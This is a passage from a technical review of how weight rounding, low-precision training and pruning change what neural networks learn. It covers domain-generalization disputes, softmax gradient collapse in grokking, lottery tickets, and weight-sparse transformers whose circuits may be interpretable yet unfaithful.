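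Their own method keeps the smoothing but trains without rounding or the straight-through gradient. It learns two endpoints for each weight and at every step picks a random point between them. A penalty pushes the endpoints at least one grid spacing apart, so that the midpoint can round up or down without leaving the trained range. The weights are rounded only once, after training. On image classifiers with rounded weights, the method matched ordinary quantization-aware training and in most cases beat it. The network with unrounded midpoint weights was also often more accurate than a normally trained one. This is good evidence that smoothing alone can find solutions that tolerate rounding, but it does not show that ordinary quantization-aware training works the same way.

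### Opposite results on new kinds of images

Two groups tested whether training with rounded weights helps image classifiers generalize to a new domain, a kind of image missing from the training data. One benchmark both groups used, PACS, has photos, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories. Researchers train on three of these domains, test on the fourth, and average the results over the four choices of test domain.

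In *QT-DoG*, Javed, Le and Salzmann (2024) trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and began rounding its weights to 7 bits partway through this training. Accuracy on unseen domains rose from 84.7% to 87.8% on PACS, and from 63.8% to 66.2% on average over five benchmarks. Rounding to 7 bits only after training lowered PACS accuracy to 83.7%, so the gain depended on training with rounded weights.

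Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets OOD*, found the reverse. They trained a ResNet-50 at full precision, then continued training with both weights and activations rounded. On DomainNet, a larger benchmark with six domains, accuracy on unseen domains fell from 40.95% to 39.14% at 4 bits. On PACS it fell from 85.29% to 57.4%.

| | Javed and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
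| What they round | Weights | Weights and activations |
| Bits in the PACS result | 7 | 4 |
| Pretraining | ImageNet, with labels | MoCo-v2, without labels |
| Training steps on PACS | 5,000, with rounding from step 2,000 | 5,000 without rounding, then 20,000 with it |
| PACS accuracy, familiar domains | 96.6% to 97.3% | 96.42% to 80.44% |
| PACS accuracy, unseen domain | 84.7% to 87.8% | 85.29% to 57.4% |

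These differences alone could account for much of the disagreement. Xia and colleagues found that rounding errors in activations can be more than 100 times as large as those in weights. The number of bits also matters. In experiments by Javed and colleagues, the benefit on PACS was largest at 7 bits and had disappeared at 4 bits, where accuracy was 84.3%.

The networks in the second study also got much worse on familiar domains, so most of the PACS result reflects a general failure to fit the task. If the problem were specific to new domains, accuracy would drop on those domains but stay the same on familiar ones.

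Coarse rounding may not be the cause of the lower accuracy. On DomainNet, accuracy on unseen domains was 39.10% at 8 bits, no better than at 4, despite the much finer grid. PACS accuracy was the same at 5 bits as at 4. Something else in the second phase of training may have lowered accuracy, such as its length or the way it learned the grid spacing. The full-precision networks did not get the extra steps, so the comparison can't separate these causes from rounding.

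### Flatter or sharper

Javed and colleagues measured flatness by moving the weights a fixed distance in random directions and recording the average rise in loss. The loss rose less for their networks with rounded weights than for ordinary ones, on both seen and unseen domains. It also rose less than for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization, and about as much as for networks trained with SWAD, a method that averages weights during training.

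Measuring flatness over a fixed distance is unreliable, however, because most of ResNet-50's weights are scale-invariant, so a network with a larger weight norm looks flatter. The measurement would be more convincing if both networks had the same weight norm.

Their test of random noise also counts against the smoothing explanation. Adding uniform noise of at most 0.000005 to the weights raised PACS accuracy to 85.6%, but noise of up to 0.0001 lowered it to 82.9%. Rounding to 7 bits improved accuracy even though it can change the weights by much more than this, up to 0.0008 if a channel's weights span a range of 0.2. Javed and colleagues suggest that rounding regularizes training in a more structured way than random noise does, but they do not identify the structure.

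Jiang and colleagues conclude that quantized training leads to sharper solutions. They base this on plots of the loss around the trained weights and on earlier work that reported the same result. But the plots compare networks with very different losses. The curvature of cross-entropy shrinks as a classifier becomes confident and correct, so a network that fits its data worse can look sharper for that reason alone.

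They also tried to recover the lost accuracy by adding a sharpness-aware objective. With adjustments to keep training stable, this raised DomainNet accuracy at 8 bits from 39.10% to 41.27%, slightly above the full-precision network. On PACS at 4 bits, it recovered only 2 of the 28 points lost. Sharpness could therefore explain the small loss on DomainNet, but there is little evidence that it explains the large one on PACS. *GAQAT* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with a similar method, also reported a 28-point drop on PACS, even though it selected checkpoints by their accuracy on the test domain.

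### What swapping the pretrained model settles

Jiang and colleagues attribute the conflict to ImageNet pretraining, which may already have taught the network about the supposedly unseen domains. To test this, they replaced their MoCo-v2 network with one pretrained on ImageNet. Its 4-bit accuracy on the art domain was 76.51%, up from 51.07%, which they describe as similar to the earlier study's result.

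The swap shows that the pretrained model strongly affects how much accuracy is lost when weights and activations are rounded to 4 bits, but it doesn't reproduce the earlier gain. Javed and colleagues had 89.8% on art without rounding and 89.1% with it, both far above 76.51%. Their improvement on PACS came mostly from sketches, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.3%, and the swap was not tested on sketches.

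The starting figure of 51.07% is also uncertain, since it matches the better of two runs on the art domain, which averaged 46.25% with a standard deviation of 4.82 points. The score may have been higher after the swap because ImageNet leaked information about the test images, or because its features are easier to round.

A leak alone cannot explain the improvement Javed and colleagues saw, because their rounded and unrounded networks started from the same pretrained weights. It could contribute if rounding helped the network keep what it had learned in pretraining. Their results on other data make a leak less likely to be the full explanation. One of these datasets, Camelyon, contains tissue images from several hospitals, and these images look nothing like ImageNet's photographs. Accuracy on images from an unseen hospital rose from 70.3% without rounding to 78.4% with it, although the first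 figure has an uncertainty of 6.4 points.

The most useful missing experiment would start from MoCo-v2, round only the weights to 7 bits, and compare the result with an unrounded network trained for the same number of steps. This would show whether the gain depends on ImageNet.

### When rounding errors stop learning

Low precision can change what a network learns even when its weights are not rounded to a coarse grid. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced one such effect to the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's logits into probabilities.

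Let m be the margin by which the correct logit exceeds the others, measured as the correct logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the other logits' exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is then log(1 + e^(−m)). A number format with p significant bits cannot register an addition to 1 smaller than about 2^(−p). When m exceeds p × log 2, the computer therefore rounds 1 + e^(−m) to exactly 1. The loss becomes zero, and so does the gradient for the correct logit. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give the limits:

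| Format | Significant bits | Margin at which the gradient vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16.6 |
| 64-bit | 53 | 36.7 |

The wrong logits still receive tiny gradients until the margin reaches about 88, where the exponentials become too small to represent. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) also distinguishes collapse by absorption, in which adding the small term to 1 gives exactly 1 after rounding, from collapse by underflow.

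Networks that learn modular addition without weight decay run into this limit easily, because they keep enlarging their logits after fitting the training pairs. Prieto and colleagues found that held-out accuracy stopped improving when the gradients began to vanish, which happened soonest in 16-bit arithmetic, later in 32-bit and last in 64-bit. Deliberately setting the correct logits' gradients to zero stopped generalization in a very similar way.

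They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly. The networks now grokked without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. Weight decay may therefore help grokking partly by keeping the logits small enough that numerical errors don't wipe out the gradient.

Replacing the exponential also changes the objective, so it does not isolate the effect of rounding error. Barron and colleagues kept the objective and rearranged the calculation so that it never adds e^(−m) to 1 before taking the gradient. They compared the standard and rearranged versions in 32-bit arithmetic, without weight decay, on the task of computing a² + b² modulo 97. Held-out accuracy rose to 61% with both. Once the margin m reached 16.6, accuracy fell to 23% with the standard version but continued rising to 85% with the rearranged one.

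Adam causes the sudden fall. Its divisors shrink while the gradients are missing, so when a gradient returns, Adam divides it by a number close to zero and takes a very large step.

Here precision alone changed the function that training reached, after both networks had fitted the training data almost perfectly. The change made the function worse and was unrelated to any preference for flat solutions. Barron and colleagues say that such large margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training, though the same error can affect the softmax inside attention layers.

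### Language models in 8 bits, 4 bits and three values

Developers usually train language models in low precision to save computation. They keep a more precise copy of the weights, round the weights and signals just before the large matrix multiplications, and leave sensitive parts such as normalization in 16 or 32 bits. In 2024, DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model mostly with 8-bit multiplications. In its tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

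Four-bit training needs more protection against errors. In 2025 NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format, and it scored 62.6% on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the same as an 8-bit version. NVIDIA's recipe rounds gradients at random: a value of 0.3 becomes 0 with probability 70% and 1 with probability 30%. The rounding error is therefore random noise with a mean of zero, but it affects the gradients and does not average the loss over nearby weights.

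Ternary models go further and allow only three values, −1, 0 and 1, multiplied by a shared scale. BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which Microsoft released in 2025, is a ternary model with two billion parameters trained on four trillion tokens. Its scale is the average size of the weights in a matrix, so any weight smaller than half the average becomes zero. If the full-precision weights followed a normal distribution, about 31% of them would round to zero. Unlike a pruned weight, a zeroed weight can return later in training if its full-precision copy grows.

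The loss and benchmark comparisons that DeepSeek and NVIDIA published show that low precision can work at scale, but they don't show whether it leads to different solutions.

### Comparing the solutions themselves

*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison that goes beyond accuracy. It applies 16 quantization methods to ten vision-language models, which match images with text. For each image, it compares the original model's internal vector with the rounded model's.

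Among models rounded after training, those that stayed closer to the original vectors tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32. With quantization-aware training, the correlation was −0.03. Among the models that became more accurate than the original, it was −0.32, so larger gains tended to go with larger changes in the vectors.

Bouguerra and colleagues conclude that training with rounding finds new minima outside the original basin. Changes in the vectors don't establish this, because a network's internal signals can change a lot within one connected region of low loss. Testing the claim would require measuring the loss along paths between the original and new weights. The method also includes extra training on 1,000 image-caption pairs, which could change the vectors even without rounding.

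Their results on reliability are mixed, which matters for the dispute over new domains. Quantization could improve accuracy, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and robustness to noisy images. It did not improve robustness to natural changes in the kind of image, and it made the models rely more on misleading cues such as backgrounds. Their proposed explanation is that rounding obscures the weakest directions in a network's signals, which carry fine detail, and leaves the strong, coarse ones. This would explain the tolerance to noise without flat minima.

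No published work appears to compare the local learning coefficient (LLC) of networks trained at different precisions. The comparison would be awkward because rounded weights are rarely at a minimum of the smooth loss, where the LLC is defined. In the one-weight example, the best grid point is 0.5, but the minimum is at 0.6. Researchers could instead train each network briefly at full precision before measuring its LLC, and compare networks at equal loss with their weights rescaled to equal length. A third group of networks, trained with random noise as large as the rounding errors, would show whether smoothing explains any difference.

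## Pruning: what removing weights does to the solution

Pruning sets a weight to zero and keeps it there, whereas rounding moves a weight by at most half a grid step. Developers prune mainly to make networks smaller or faster, although some researchers train transformers with mostly zero weights to make them easier to interpret. Jin, Carbin and colleagues note in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022) that pruning can often remove 80% to 90% of a network's weights without increasing its test error.

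### Choosing which weights to remove

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Curvature-based pruning instead estimates how much each removal would raise the loss, using the same approximation as for rounding, ½eᵀHe. If the change e affects only weight wᵢ and takes it from its trained value to zero, this becomes

sᵢ = ½hᵢᵢwᵢ²,

where hᵢᵢ is the curvature along that weight. This quantity is the weight's saliency. The approach goes back to *Optimal Brain Damage*, a 1989 paper by Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla.

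Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the correct output is 0.2x₁ + x₂. The inputs are uncorrelated, and their average squares are 100 and 1. The squared-error loss is then 100(w₁ − 0.2)² + (w₂ − 1)².

| Weight | Trained value | Curvature | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.2 | 200 | 4 |
| w₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Magnitude pruning removes w₁, which raises the loss to 4. The saliency rule removes w₂, which raises it only to 1. If the first input were measured in units ten times as large, w₁ would be 2 and magnitude pruning would remove w₂ instead, but the saliencies would stay the same. Magnitude pruning therefore depends on how the weights are scaled, just as raw sharpness does.

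The full Hessian of a language model is too large to compute, so developers use scores that take less computation. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. In the example, this gives 2 and 1, the square roots of the saliencies. SparseGPT also accounts for correlations between inputs, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the ones it removes.

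Adjusting the remaining weights after removing one can matter a lot. If the inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the loss might be (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². At the solution (1, 1), removing either weight raises the loss to 1, which matches its saliency. Raising the other weight to 2 then brings the loss back to zero. Removing both weights raises the loss to 4, twice the sum of their saliencies.

Because removals interact in this way, iterative pruning works in rounds. Each round trains the network, removes a fraction of the remaining weights (often 20%), and trains again. Eleven rounds at 20% leave about 9% of the weights.

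### Flat directions that never reach zero

When two inputs are equal, their weights can move along a flat direction until one weight reaches zero. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier work that traced degeneracy to this kind of linear dependence among a network's activations and among its gradients.

Other flat directions do not help pruning, so a very degenerate network can be impossible to prune. Suppose a model multiplies 100 weights together and the product should be 1. Every solution has 99 flat directions and a local learning coefficient (LLC) of only 1/2. But setting any one weight to zero makes the output zero, and adjusting the other 99 cannot fix this.

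*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) defines a network's effective parameter count as twice its local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC is measured at a chosen tolerance, on a loss that compares outputs with those of the trained network. A network that outputs the product of 100 weights has an effective parameter count of 1, but pruning must keep all 100 weights.

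Even when pruning is possible, how much it harms the network depends on the axes used to represent the weights. If a unit has incoming weights (3, 4), rotating its inputs and weights together can turn the weights into (5, 0) without changing the output. The second weight can then be removed with no effect on the output, although the LLC is the same as before. *DenoiseRotator* (2025) applies rotations to language models to concentrate importance in fewer weights before pruning. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) does this for fully connected networks, but requires activation functions compatible with the rotation.

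Urdshals and colleagues, who related rounding error to the LLC in the Pythia language models, also report a pruning experiment in an appendix to *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They set the weight matrices of randomly chosen attention heads to zero, then retrained for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate. The loss rose so unevenly as they removed more heads that they did not plot the results against the LLC. The experiment therefore provides no evidence for the link they propose between the LLC and compressibility. The unevenness may be partly due to the random choice of heads, since one draw can include an important head that another misses.

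The results were clearer for factorization, which discards the smallest singular values of weight matrices. The fraction of parameters that a model had to keep mostly rose with its estimated LLC, though it levelled off in the largest model. Factorization does not depend on the choice of axes, which may have made the results clearer. As with rounding, however, the fraction and the estimated LLC both rose with training time.

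### Lottery tickets

In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin asked whether a pruned network could have learned the task without the weights that pruning removed. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Winning Lottery Tickets* (2021) sets out their procedure:

1. Train the full network from random starting weights.
2. Remove the smallest weights.
3. Return the surviving weights to their original starting values.
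4. Train again, and repeat until few enough weights remain.

Some of the pruned networks, once trained, were at least as accurate as the full network. Frankle and Carbin called these winning tickets. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is that large, randomly initialized networks already contain such subnetworks.

The same subnetworks trained poorly from new random weights, so their starting values mattered. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found that keeping the signs of the original values was enough for them to train well. They also found masks, which specify the weights to keep, that gave an untrained random network 86% accuracy on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives about 10%. Choosing which weights to remove can therefore partly substitute for training. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*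 (2026), which studies small models whose features can be read directly, likewise treats a ticket as the combination of a mask and its initial values.

### Why rewinding works

In larger networks, resetting the remaining weights to their random starting values after pruning usually fails, but rewinding them to their values from slightly later in training can work. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied why in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Their pruned ResNet-20 networks matched the full network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when restarted from step 2,000, but not from step 0 or 250.

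"Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" measured test error along the straight line between the solutions from successive rounds of pruning. When pruning succeeded, the error did not rise along the line. When pruning removed too many weights and accuracy fell, an error barrier appeared between the solutions. The mask therefore seems to identify a subspace that still crosses the low-error region around the previous solution. Training returns to that region because, from a late enough rewind point, it is robust to disturbances. It also returned there after random changes as large as those from pruning.

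The first round can be an exception, because the full network may not yet be stable enough at the rewind point. On ImageNet, a low-error line linked each successful solution to the next, but after many rounds, a barrier lay on the straight line between the earliest and latest ones. Repeated pruning can thus move the solution a long way through one curved basin without crossing a barrier.

Paul and colleagues also explain why one cannot remove most of the weights at once. If D weights remain and pruning moves them a distance R, their theory limits the fraction that a single round can remove to about

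(1/D) Σ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²), with rᵢ² = 2ε/hᵢ,

where ε is the tolerated rise in error and the hᵢ are the Hessian's eigenvalues. A flat direction adds almost 1 to the sum and a steep one almost nothing. Suppose ε is 0.01, R is 1, a fifth of the directions have curvature 1, and the rest have 0.001. The limit is then 77%. If the flatter directions have curvature 0.1 instead, it falls to 14%.

The formula predicted the limit of random pruning well. Magnitude pruning could slightly exceed that limit because the smallest weights tended to lie along flatter directions. Magnitude is therefore a better guide to saliency in these networks than in the two-weight example, though Paul and colleagues leave open why.

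The loss landscape became sharper with each round, which lowered the limit. Retraining helped by producing new small weights to remove. Retraining at the final, low learning rate produced fewer of them and worked less well. Restarting the learning rate schedule without rewinding the weights to their early values also worked, so rewinding is not necessary for successful pruning.

### The information in a mask

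The choice of which weights to keep may itself depend on the data, so a network pruned from a million weights to 50,000 may be less simple than it looks. In the three-weight model, removing w₃ leaves x and removing w₁ leaves x², and both fit the training example. Someone who also knows that an input of 3 should give 9 will remove w₁, and the mask then stores information about that second example.

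*No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) therefore defines an effective parameter count that is, up to logarithmic factors, the number of surviving weights plus the mutual information between the mask and the data. Mutual information is the number of bits the mask reveals about the data, so it is zero for a mask chosen without looking at the data. There are about 2^286,000 ways to keep 50,000 weights out of a million, so a mask could hold up to 286,000 bits, nearly six for each surviving weight. The LLC of the pruned network also omits this information if it is computed by varying only the surviving weights.

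"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" proves that if a network fits noisy training data more closely than the noise should allow, its output must change steeply somewhere. The minimum steepness is proportional to 1/√p, where p is the effective parameter count, so reducing p to a hundredth of its value raises the minimum tenfold. A large effective parameter count is therefore necessary for a smooth fit, but does not guarantee one.

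This could explain why winning tickets exist but are hard to find with little computation. In a broad comparison by Frankle and colleagues, methods that prune before training barely beat random removal, and by this account their masks contain too little information about the data. In tests on noisy data, Kumar, Luo and Sellke found that networks with masks from iterative pruning memorized more of the training set than networks of the same size pruned before training. This is only indirect evidence for the theory, because a mask could also help by making the remaining weights easier to train. The theorem does not apply to language models trained on each text only once, since they do not fit the noise in their data.

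Masks for language models still depend on the text used to choose them. In *GPrune-LLM* (2026), adding a second text collection when scoring the weights lowered perplexity on that collection from 154 to as little as 114, but average accuracy on other tasks fell from 45.7% to between 42.0% and 42.8%.

### Extra training or a smaller network

Pruned networks sometimes generalize better than the originals, and early researchers attributed this to their smaller size. But iterative pruning also retrains a network many times, restarting the learning rate schedule each time. Jin and colleagues used image classifiers to separate the effect of size from that of extra training. They gave some full networks the same extra training without removing weights, and trained narrower networks for the usual time. They also repeated the comparisons with some of the training labels replaced at random.

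| Alternative to pruning | Original labels | Some random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training, full size | As good or better | Worse in 9 of 13 tests |
| Ordinary training, narrower network | Worse in 4 of 5 tests | At most 2.1 points worse |

With the original labels, extra training can therefore account for the whole benefit of pruning. For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, removing weights made no difference to test error as long as more than 1% of them remained. At the sparsity with the best generalization, pruned networks also tended to have a lower training loss than full networks trained for the ordinary time, so their advantage came from a better fit rather than a simpler solution at the same loss.

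With random labels, the pruned network's smaller size mattered more. When 60% of the labels were random, pruning improved VGG-16's test accuracy by 34.6 points, and extra training alone did not match this gain. The full network fitted the wrong labels almost as well as the correct ones, while the pruned network failed to fit many of the wrong labels.

However, a smaller network does not always memorize less. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) show in *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* that moderate pruning before training improves a guarantee on generalization for the networks they analyze. With heavy pruning, training can still fit the data by memorizing noise, but the network does no better than guessing on new examples.

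In the closest recent test on language models, Xu and colleagues instead examined whether a pruned model beats one of the same size trained from scratch. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of it, and retrained the rest on 50 billion more. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| Method and what it removed | Pruned | Scratch, 50 billion tokens | Scratch, 250 billion tokens |
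|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth, whole layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Minitron-width, channels | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| FLAP, attention heads and channels | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA, channels | 65.9% | 58.4% | 65.3% |
| Wanda, single weights | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |
| SparseGPT, single weights | 67.5% | 61.9% | 66.3% |

Pruning gave a clear head start over training from scratch, but this almost disappeared when 81% of the model was removed. Xu and colleagues conclude that models trained from scratch on all 250 billion tokens catch up with models pruned by removing larger parts, but not with those pruned by removing single weights. FLAP and Sheared LLaMA are exceptions, since they remove larger parts and still outperformed training from scratch. The differences in the 250-billion-token comparison are also small, and the study did not measure variation between runs.

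These results show that weights inherited from a larger model can be useful, but because Xu and colleagues compared models of equal size, they do not show that pruning makes a model generalize better than the unpruned original. Single-pass training also leaves little memorized noise for pruning to remove, so the benefit that Jin and colleagues found with random labels may not carry over.

### Errors that average accuracy hides

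Even when a pruned network keeps its average accuracy, it can give different answers on particular examples. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and took the most common answer for each image. They then counted the images whose most common answer had changed, and the classes whose accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than the average. These are their results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images:

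| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit rounding | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit rounding (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The lowest counts are weak evidence of an effect. A test at the 5% level flags about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, and even 16-bit rounding, which barely changes a network, changed the answers for about 2,000 images. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between training runs. Heavy pruning had a far larger effect. Removing 70% of the weights lowered average accuracy by less than two points but affected more than a third of the classes, and the losses were concentrated in fewer classes than the gains.

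The changed images were also hard for unpruned networks, which classified only about 40% of them correctly. In a study with 85 people, participants judged that 20% of the changed images had a wrong or inadequate label and that 44% required telling apart very similar categories, compared with 9% of the other images in both cases. Some of the predictions that pruning changes are therefore for images whose correct label is unclear.

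Jin and colleagues report that pruning harmed particular groups of examples only at fairly high sparsity, and that narrower networks showed the same pattern. So the cause may be the network's smaller size rather than pruning itself.

Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated the analysis on text, using the transformer BERT and an older type of network. With the most accurate pruning method, removing half of BERT's weights changed the most common answer on 5% of the examples in a test of logical inference, and removing 90% changed it on 13%. The affected texts were on average slightly harder to read, scoring at most 3% higher on readability measures, and at most 2% longer. Accuracy fell much more on these examples than overall, partly because Tropeano and colleagues selected them for having changed answers.

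They did not test models that generate text. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) did, and found that as more weights are pruned, performance declines much more slowly on reasoning tasks than on language modeling. Pruning therefore affects these models' abilities unevenly too, but comparing tasks cannot show whether performance falls most on the hardest or rarest examples within each task.

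## Whether these choices make networks easier to interpret

Pruning might make a network easier to understand because it leaves fewer connections to explain. Nanda and colleagues could describe almost everything a small transformer did on modular addition. Researchers have not managed to describe language models as completely, and one suspected reason is how these models store features.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

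Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three features: French text, quotation marks and dates. In superposition, it represents them as three vectors 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then responds to all three unrelated features, and someone who studies it alone can't tell whether a value of −0.5 means quotation marks or dates.

The overlap also causes interference. If the next layer measures French text by the first neuron's value, quotation marks without French text give −0.5 instead of 0. A rectified linear unit can set this negative value to 0, so the arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

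Wider layers have less interference between features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a geometric bound on this interference. When far more than m vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest overlap between two of them is at least about 1/√m. This is about 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions, so a wide layer can hold many more features than it has neurons.

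Researchers often try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's signals as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. But neurons may be more readable than this practice implies. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do.

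### Measuring interpretability

In many studies, researchers look for circuits by treating neurons and channels as nodes and the weights between them as edges, then searching for the smallest set of nodes that can perform a task. A circuit is sufficient if the network can still perform the task when researchers freeze every other node at its average activation. It is necessary if the network fails when they freeze the circuit's own nodes instead. If a network has two circuits that can each perform the task alone, both are sufficient but neither is necessary.

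Another measure is whether a written description of a neuron or weight predicts its behaviour on new text. With either measure, the networks being compared should have equal loss.

### Training with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each AdamW update, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Every weight still received gradients, so a zeroed weight could become nonzero again, unlike a pruned one.

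With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels. This makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many channels. Gao and colleagues also let only a quarter of the activations be nonzero, which helped a little more.

They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set or "+=" if it is a string. For each task, they learned which nodes to keep by minimizing the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes. The search stopped at a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

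At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. The circuits were also necessary, since freezing their few nodes severely damaged performance.

Counting edges favours sparse models, though. A hundred nodes fully connected to another hundred have 10,000 edges, but only about 100 if 1% of the weights are nonzero. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on models trained on simple stories, but counted nodes instead. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of them did, and by a smaller margin.

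### Two circuits, step by step

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. An early feed-forward layer turns the opening quotation mark into two signals. One neuron is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to decide where to look. The final token therefore attends to the opening mark.
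3. The head copies the second signal from the opening mark to the final token.
4. A positive copy raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative copy raises the score of a single one.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues hope such short lists of edges will let people trace circuits without choosing a task first.

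A second circuit determines whether one or two brackets should close a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists wrongly, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count, because the search for the circuit did not optimize for predicting new failures.

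Only three circuits were examined by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread across several nodes that also did other things.

### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss. More training text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

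Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to scale to the most capable models. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the work, accepts these limits because zero weights guarantee that the features interact sparsely.

One way around this drawback is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between their signals. In an early test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, whose probability of producing a closing single quotation mark then rose steeply. This suggests the two models represent the feature in related ways, but the test covered only two tasks in four-layer models.

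### Small circuits can misdescribe a network

A circuit can perform a task in a way that the full network does not. Drori invented a nonsense task in which "is" should follow a sentence about a man and "when" should follow a sentence about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. By comparison, a circuit for choosing the correct pronoun needed about 10 nodes. Other circuits left out attention patterns that the full network relied on. Some of their nodes also responded to different things once the search had removed the other nodes.

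The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". If the two names always have opposite genders, a circuit can predict the pronoun from the first name's gender or from the opposite of the second's. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The full network was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it must usually have used the first name, but many of the 77 successful searches ended with a circuit that was almost always wrong on those sentences.

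Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used average activations. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, while adding about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The results therefore apply less directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. They are evidence against the search method rather than sparse training.

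A reader of Drori's post explains that such a search can miss important nodes when their effects cancel. If two nodes add 5 and −5 to an output, removing both leaves the output unchanged, although each matters a lot. The reader recommends testing circuits by removing random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the search can't rely on such cancellations.

### Normalization and its removal

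Normalization also lets small circuits look better than they are. Suppose one part of a network adds (3, 0) to the final signal, another adds (0, 4), and normalization divides the total by its length, 5. The first part then contributes 0.6. If the search for a small circuit removes the second part, the length falls to 3 and the first part's contribution rises to 1, although its output is unchanged. When Drori fixed the divisors at the full network's values, the circuits needed to reach the same task loss were much larger. The circuits found this way generalized better to same-gender sentences in a larger model but worse in a smaller one.

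Two projects removed LayerNorm from trained GPT-2 models. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the changing divisors with constants and fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on about 500 million tokens. Its loss rose by about 0.05. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did the same for every size of GPT-2, and the loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by about 0.03.

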